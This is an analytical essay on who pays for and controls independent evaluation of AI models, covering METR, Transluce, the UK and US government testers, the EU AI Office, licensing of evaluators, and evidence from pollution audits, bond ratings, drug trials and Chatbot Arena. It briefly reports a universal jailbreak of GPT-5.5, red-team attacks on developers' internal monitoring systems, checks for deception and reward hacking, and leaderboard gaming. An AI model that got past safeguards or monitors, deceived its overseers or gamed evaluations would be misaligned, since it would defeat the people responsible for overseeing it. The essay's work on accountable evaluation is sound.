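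In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. That would last more than eight years at its 2025 rate of spending, but METR plans a more ambitious programme that includes investigating incidents and testing developers' monitoring systems. The money is also promised rather than in hand, and some of it may arrive over several years. Still, $71 million is strong evidence against the claim that only developers can afford serious evaluation.

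METR does accept free use of the models. It pays nothing for tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for usage. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 of tokens that OpenAI paid for, equal to about 5% of METR's 2025 budget. Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. With $71 million in commitments, METR could now buy some of these tokens at the public price, which would make it easier to say no to a developer. It couldn't do this for an unreleased model, which has no public price.

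Transluce has a less strict policy, which allows paid evaluations and donations from developers' employees, but it is taking no payment for its current work inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December 2026, to check how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. It also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

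Refusing a fee doesn't remove Transluce's ties to the industry. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* mentions that developers have used its systems to align models such as Claude 4. If Transluce later evaluated those models, it would partly be judging the effects of its own tools.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access to its systems, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job because it is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

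METR, which supplies some of the evidence, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. A ban on payments does not address such ties. It may even make them harder to see, since an evaluator can truthfully say that it takes no money from a company where its staff have close friends.

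METR's defenders could reply that few people understand frontier models and many of them know each other. Brundage and colleagues accept that strict rules could leave too few qualified auditors, and suggest that a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit. That is a reasonable compromise, but a shortage of experts doesn't explain the shared office. METR could move to another office, and it could keep staff with close friends at Anthropic off its Anthropic work. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would cost very little next to $71 million.

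Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre that METR split off from. METR also recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

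If that grant is part of the $71 million, it makes up about a seventh of the total. METR could lose a seventh of its funding and carry on, whereas Epoch AI would struggle without its main donor, Coefficient Giving. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says that its first large grant came through a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. So METR's donors are more varied than Gyges suggests. But the people who fund AI safety do have social ties to the people who build AI, and these ties have become a political problem. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

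The complaint about size is harder to answer. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that more than a few of METR's staff evaluate models. METR lists 25 people as technical staff, so "a few" may be too low, but 25 people can't follow everything at one large developer, let alone several. More money will help only up to a point, because METR recruits people who could work for the developers instead, and Barnes wrote that rising pay at AI companies limited whom it could hire. A larger team would also come from the same social circle unless METR recruited more widely.

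METR does publish bad news about Anthropic. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. These reports count in METR's favour, though perhaps less than they seem to, because an Anthropic employee initiated the first exercise and a company benefits from learning about vulnerabilities it can fix. Publishing a finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable model would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

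The strongest objection to the case for unpaid evaluation is that evaluators such as METR still depend on developers for access, which developers can withdraw. In its early 2026 assessment of four developers, METR allowed each company to withdraw without any public notice. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Careful researchers often drop weak claims, and METR stands by its conclusions, but it says its need for good relations with the companies affected these judgement calls, even though none had paid it a fee. The calls look much like the four debatable cases that the imaginary consultancy counted as passes.

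A ban on payment still makes an evaluator harder to punish. If Anthropic cut off METR, METR would keep its staff and donors, could tell the public what had happened, and could go on testing Anthropic's released models. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic's fees might have to lay people off. Evaluators can also make a refusal more embarrassing for the developer. Transluce will publish what access it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on letting companies withdraw without public notice. OpenAI can still decline, however, until a law requires it to grant access.

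## The case for public authority over evaluation

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, a new OpenAI model that could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from using this ability, but within six hours the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model.

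Taxpayers fund the institute, so it had no fee to lose, but it lacked legal power. A law could have required OpenAI to provide the final version and to wait until somebody had checked it. It could also have barred OpenAI from retaliating for a bad report by shutting the institute out of its next model. Donors can't give an evaluator these powers, and a developer that grants them by contract can decline to renew the contract.

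GPT-5.5 may well have been safe. OpenAI could monitor requests and ban suspicious accounts, as Transformer acknowledges. A government that can delay releases will also sometimes delay a safe model. If developers submitted 100 safe models a year and evaluators wrongly failed one in 20, the law would delay five of them. A sensible law would delay releases only for the most serious findings, let developers appeal quickly and use milder remedies, such as a published warning, for everything else.

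The law also has to bind the company that holds the evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a case in Michigan, where the unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to get data out of its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to supply it completely and on time, which hampered the audits. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model would likewise depend on the developer if a regulator asked how the model was trained.

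### Governments that test models themselves

The UK institute is good evidence that a government can do this work. It has a budget of £66 million a year and about four times as many technical staff as METR, although critics of public testing argue that governments hire slowly and pay less than developers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it publishes findings that developers may not like, including the GPT-5.5 jailbreak.

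The institute has no statutory right to test anything, though, so developers may refuse. When Anthropic, a private company, restricted its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, it in effect chose which public authorities could examine a security risk. According to Transformer, Anthropic gave the institute access, while CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had none.

The UK AI Security Institute also coordinates the international network of public testing bodies. Members agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, but the institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to keep secret as an unsettled question. Publishing every detail of a test for weapons knowledge could help someone trying to build the weapon.

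The United States has done much worse. Its testing body, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The US government spends only a little more on CAISSI than donors recently spent on METR.

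Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsors a bill to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law. He thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A House committee advanced the bill in June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. For now, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), but a developer that doesn't want the government to see its model can decline to sign.

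A government tester is also exposed to political pressure. The Commerce Department hired a director for CAISSI in April, fired that person within days and then appointed Chris Fall, who resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The centre has had no permanent head since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

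Some people welcome closer ties to the president, because officials near him might get more attention and money. Those officials might also find it harder to publish a report that embarrasses a company the president likes. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, but the centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Criticising a Chinese model carries little political risk in Washington, so the GLM-5.2 assessment is weak evidence that the centre could publish a bad result for an American model.

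Congress could give the director a fixed term, guarantee several years of funding and require the centre to publish results by a deadline. The idea has some support on the right. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) called for more funding and protection against political turnover, but also for the centre to carry out the administration's AI priorities. A later Congress could repeal such protections, but a repeal is slower and easier to notice than a private instruction from the White House.

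Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs national security agencies to measure models' hacking abilities. The agencies set a classified threshold and ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model that crosses it, before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners" such as infrastructure companies. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* explains. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

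Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would give attackers ideas and let developers train their models to pass it. The government could still publish how it chooses models, how many it has tested and how many crossed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

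The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and don't depend on developers' money, and their existing technical staff would reduce the hiring problem. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be better placed to disagree with OpenAI than with the government.

Industry can influence a public tester without paying it. CAISI's official duties include acting as industry's main contact in government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. An agency that promotes an industry abroad may be reluctant to publish evidence that the industry needs stricter rules at home.

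A small agency also has to rely on outside expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published DualChem in October through a partnership with CAISSI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Such a benchmark could rank Scale's own customers. With $10 million a year, CAISSI may have few alternatives to such help, but it should at least keep a holdout set written by people who don't work for developers.

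The European Commission has much stronger powers. Its AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model and require access to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw it. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

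The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve each model before release. The Commission can evaluate a model when it can't tell from the developer's documents whether the developer is following the rules, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU. Some evaluations will therefore happen after people have started using the model. The AI Office also needs outside expertise and gets some of it through its technical contract with METR. Still, because the Commission can compel access, developers have good reason to cooperate when it asks.

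None of these bodies is likely to tell a law firm whether a model drafts sound contracts. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and the UK institute's best-known work is also about security. A government that wanted to test AI in every profession would have to hire lawyers, doctors, accountants and many others, which is a good reason to license and supervise private evaluators instead.

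### Licensing private evaluators

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private evaluator that a government licenses or recognises to check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes how IVOs could check a tutoring program a company has built on a frontier model. Lawmakers would decide which kinds of program need a check. A designation body would license IVOs with expertise in education. Companies would have to pay into a separately governed fund, which would assign one of those IVOs to the program.

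Before testing, the IVO would write down which version it would examine, what it wanted to find out and what evidence it needed. A company that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. After the test, the company could dispute the findings or fix the faults and ask for a retest. Regulators, courts, insurers and schools would then decide what to do with the results.

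The findings would cover only that version of the tutor and that use, so the developer couldn't cite them as proof that its model was safe in a hospital. A model might need an evaluation when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when the employer uses it to draft emails. An IVO's licence would also cover only certain kinds of work. Evaluating each use separately suits professional work better than a single verdict on a model, because a model that writes good legal summaries may still give bad tax advice.

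It could also require up to 150 evaluations of a single model if 30 professions each used the model in five ways. The paper notes that leading developers release a new model about every two months, so repeating them for each release could mean up to 900 evaluations a year for one developer. Lawmakers would have to limit compulsory checks to uses that could do serious harm, as the paper recommends.

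The paper also proposes that "insufficient evidence" be a valid finding. Suppose an IVO has to check 40 claims about a developer's safeguards, but the developer supplies records for only 30, and those 30 claims are true. An IVO that could only pass or fail the developer might pass it, and the developer would learn that it can benefit from withholding the ten most embarrassing records. Under the proposal, the IVO would report that it had confirmed 30 claims and couldn't assess ten because the records were missing.

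A finding of "insufficient evidence" would need consequences, because a developer might otherwise accept it repeatedly as long as customers kept buying its model. A regulator could treat the finding as a failure when the developer has the records and won't share them, and allow more time when the records don't exist. Some evaluators might also use the finding to avoid an argument with a powerful company. The written plan would discourage this, because the designation body could use it to check whether the IVO had asked for the right evidence.

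A licence alone won't stop evaluators from competing to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. If a state licensed five IVOs and one was more lenient than the others, every developer might choose that one. If the fund assigned IVOs at random, each developer would have a one in five chance of getting the lenient one. The paper proposes that the fund screen IVOs for competence first, then use rotation or a competition to choose among those that qualify.

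Most of the bodies in this design don't exist yet, including the designation body, the fund and the institutions that would certify evaluators and check their methods. They would have to compete for already scarce experts. The four people who wrote the paper, including Rumman Chowdhury, belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and more compulsory evaluation could bring work to organisations like theirs. A government could start with one or two high-risk uses and expand the system if it worked.

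### What US laws require so far

Several US states have adopted parts of this system, and Congress is considering a national version. The table is based on the paper's review of legislation up to October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo evaluation | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | No one, though auditors must be competent and independent |
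| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | No one | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, a pilot with up to five IVOs | No one | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | No one | Attorney general |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

Illinois makes evaluation compulsory but doesn't license evaluators, while California and Connecticut approve evaluators that no company has to use. The federal FRONTIER AI Act would combine compulsory evaluation with approved evaluators. In August, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September and for new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Like Illinois's law, the bill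 addresses catastrophic risks, so it would do little for a hospital choosing between two AI medical assistants.

Under California's law, a lenient IVO could obey the rules on payment and conduct and still attract most of the business. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge the company it assesses a market rate as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must develop procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. But companies can choose their own IVOs, and the agency doesn't have to inspect or repeat any evaluations.

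A company might hire an IVO voluntarily to protect itself in court. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the California law makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Connecticut offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases. These protections would encourage more evaluation, but a company that mainly wants legal protection will prefer a lenient evaluator if the court gives its report the same weight as a strict evaluator's. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would make this worse by protecting IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

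Illinois's law is stronger. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and developers must publish a summary and a redacted report. But the audit largely tests whether a developer follows the safety framework it wrote itself, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A developer that promises less will therefore find it easier to pass.

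Illinois's penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue, and a developer that large could pay it more easily than it could delay a profitable model by a week. The EU's maximum fine for the same developer would be 200 times as large.

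Industry has influenced several of these laws. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that, according to the NYU centre, industry heavily influenced. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of California's bill that would have created a commission on AI standards and safety, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency. Illinois lawmakers postponed the start from 2027 to 2028 and made changes that addressed concerns from Anthropic and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

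Some of these changes may have improved the laws. Anthropic knows more than most legislators about how an audit could leak dangerous information, and the Illinois amendments clarified what auditors must check and what qualifications they need. But developers will keep their influence when officials write the detailed rules. California's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law reserves no places for the lawyers, doctors and accountants who use AI at work.

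### An auditor of auditors

Licensed evaluators also need someone to check their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", which could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do bad work. The government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards. They prefer a nonprofit because it could adapt more quickly than a government department, and because they don't want to depend entirely on governments for technical skill. They also want accreditation to have different levels and specialties, so that clients could tell an expert in cybersecurity from an expert in medical AI.

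Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board is a private nonprofit that supervises the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. Listed companies and securities dealers must pay its fees and can face legal action if they don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's financial markets regulator, approves the board's budget. An auditor therefore can't reduce the board's income by complaining about a harsh inspection, although politicians can still put pressure on the commission.

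The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the client. It keeps criticisms of a firm's general quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a reason to improve, but a client may hire a firm before learning about a serious weakness.

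Research suggests that these inspections improve auditing. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the board could not inspect because their countries kept its inspectors out. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

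Both studies measure audit quality indirectly. An auditor who expects an inspection might issue more warnings out of caution, including some that are unwarranted. But the auditors probably changed their behaviour in response to the inspectors, so the evidence supports trying similar inspections for AI.

Inspection could also make an evaluator more likely to be caught softening a report. In the example of the $2 million client, honest reporting is more profitable once the chance of being caught is above one in ten. If inspectors recognised half of the softened reports they examined, they would have to examine more than one report in five to exceed that threshold. A board could do this for a few large audits of frontier developers, but it would be expensive for hundreds of evaluations of professional work.

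Some parts of an AI evaluation would be harder to inspect than a company's accounts. The company's invoices and bank statements usually still exist a year later, but a developer may have replaced the model by then. Evaluators would have to keep every question and answer, and developers would have to preserve the version tested. Accountants also have detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, while experts still disagree about how to measure many of the things AI evaluators test. An inspector could therefore confirm that an evaluator had followed its method without noticing that the method measured the wrong thing.

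The accounting board has also had a problem with close ties to the firms it inspects. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former employees of the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then revised working papers so inspectors would be less likely to find faults. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams. An AI board would recruit from a much smaller group of experts, so it would need the waiting periods between industry and audit jobs that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

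The board's fees pay for inspections but not for the audits. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor can lose a client by being strict. A government that copied this model for AI would be relying on inspections to outweigh the incentive to be lenient. If inspections couldn't do that, the government would also have to take the choice of evaluator away from developers.

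## Does the source of payment change what evaluators find?

The best evidence on this question comes from outside AI and includes one randomised experiment on what happens when companies can no longer choose or pay their auditors.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose about half of 473 factories, changed this arrangement for them, and kept the rest as a control group (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

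Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their right to work if they filed a false report. But control factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements and wrote down acceptable numbers.

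In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

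Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked a sample of control factories and found that ordinary audits often understated pollution. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air), with most just below it. The rechecks found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the ordinary auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Under the new rules, about 5% did, a reduction of roughly 80%.

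The result doesn't seem to come from more honest auditors joining the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups, and those 15 reported more pollution at factories under the new rules than at the others.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, and most of the difference came from the dirtiest factories. Part of the difference is due to a few control factories with extreme readings, and capping those readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten. An honest AI evaluation would give a developer much less reason to fix its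 model if a bad result had no consequences.

The experiment can't show which change produced the effect, because the treated factories got all of them together. There were too few factories to test each change separately, and the researchers expected the changes to depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still get more business, and rechecks alone would be a weak deterrent. If the regulator assigned auditors but paid them too little to take samples, they might keep inventing the readings.

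Accuracy bonuses and rechecks may also have affected what auditors reported. Reported pollution at treated factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible at once, so something else could have caused the rise. Auditors reported more accurately at control factories after a recent recheck. A pooled fund for AI evaluation that changed only who pays would therefore copy only part of the treatment, and could have a much smaller effect.

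Bond ratings isolate the effect of payment better, though nobody assigned the payers at random. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied what happened when the agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) switched in 1974 from charging investors to charging bond issuers. Its competitor Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so Moody's rating of the same bond could serve as a benchmark.

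While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging bond issuers instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a stronger conflict of interest, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality. This makes other explanations less likely, since a general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised its other ratings too.

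Higher ratings aren't always less accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh while investors paid for its ratings. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) concluded that issuer payment gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the conflict of interest. It points out that even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the 2008 crisis, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But they would also default less often if an agency rated every bond one grade too high, and investors who trusted those ratings would lend to every issuer at too low an interest rate.

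Other research suggests that the amount of business at stake also matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. AI evaluators have few potential clients, some enormous, so if the same pattern holds for them, they could face strong pressure.

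Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron are the usual example of this pressure. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts that Andersen had failed to expose. It had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below the 10% or 15% at which auditors start to worry about a single client. But the partners who handled the account depended on Enron much more than the firm did. The Accenture team that evaluates Anthropic could likewise depend on Anthropic much more than Accenture does.

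Enron is only one case, and auditors also miss fraud for reasons unrelated to fees. Congress responded to Enron by putting auditors under an oversight board, which some people now want to copy for AI. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had also asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but it didn't do so.

### Good methods and favourable results

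Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers. Research on drug trials suggests that a sponsor can get favourable results without false reporting, and sometimes without any flaw in the methods that a reader could find.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would, or between 58 and 69 allowing for statistical uncertainty.

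The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality. The reviewers found no difference in how studies randomised their patients, how they dealt with patients who dropped out or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often.

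A well-run study can still favour its sponsor. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative, or with too low a dose of a good one. It can measure the outcome on which its drug does best, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. Favourable results may also have an innocent explanation, since companies may fund trials of products that already look likely to work. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable results, but sponsorship was not assigned at random, so some of the difference could come from the choice of products. They rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

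The review has very little evidence on safety findings. Only four papers compared results on harm, and their combined estimate ranges from sponsored studies being about a third less likely than other studies to report favourable results to being almost three times as likely. This is a serious gap in applying the review to AI, since much of the dispute over AI evaluation is about dangerous behaviour.

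The choice of question matters just as much in professional work. Suppose a developer pays a university to compare its legal model with a competitor's. The university hires good lawyers, hides the names of the models and publishes everything. But the developer has asked for a test of contract review, where it knows its model is strong, and the competitor's model is a year old. Every number in the report would be correct, but a law firm that needs help with litigation would learn almost nothing from it. Checking the university's methods wouldn't reveal the problem, so the firm would have to ask who chose the task and the competing model.

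### Publishing the best of many results

A developer can also run many tests and publish only the best result. The most detailed evidence on this in AI concerns Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Leaving ties aside, a model that is d points ahead of another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and a 17-point lead about 52%.

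*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

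Publishing only the best of several scores gives a developer an advantage even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose it submits five identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Different people ask them different questions, so by chance they score 1188, 1195, 1201, 1204 and 1212. The average is 1200, but the developer publishes 1212.

If the scores are normally distributed around the true score with standard deviation σ, the best of n scores will exceed the true score by c × σ on average, where c depends only on n. The table uses a σ of 10 points, which corresponds to a margin of error of about 20 points.

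| Identical copies tested | c | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1206 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1212 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1215 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1220 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1222 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few copies. If the first developer submitted 27 copies and a second developer submitted one copy of a slightly better model, with a true score of 1210, the second developer would on average rank lower.

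If the website discarded the old votes after choosing the best of 27 copies and collected new ones, the chosen copy would again score about 1200, losing its 20-point advantage. If the website combined equal numbers of old and new votes, the copy would keep about half of that advantage.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the better of two scores exploits that noise.

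Arena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of the paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena points out that these numbers depend on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks as new votes come in. By the formula above, luck would produce an 11-point gain if σ were about 5, which is plausible for a score based on several thousand votes. A model with an 11-point lead wins only 51.6% of contests, though the lead can still move it up several places when scores are close.

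Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. Arena has its own reputation to defend. It said that any developer could test privately and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

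In practice, the versions a developer tests aren't identical. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may be a real difference in how much voters liked the answers, which fresh votes wouldn't remove. Arena's team wrote in a post on X, quoted by The Decoder, that if private testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences", "that's a positive thing". It is good if voters can judge the answers, but a patient may prefer a friendly and confident answer to a correct one, so a developer that chooses versions by popular vote could make its model worse at medicine.

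Private testing also gives developers practice material, because Arena shares conversations with them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models that anyone can download together received less than a third. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this benchmark consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI, so the gain may not carry over to a leaderboard where people vote. That objection is fair, but the researchers' worry is still reasonable, because developers that see more of the questions can prepare for them better.

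### Llama 4 and Arena's new rules

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they didn't find it better than several models ranked below it, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get.

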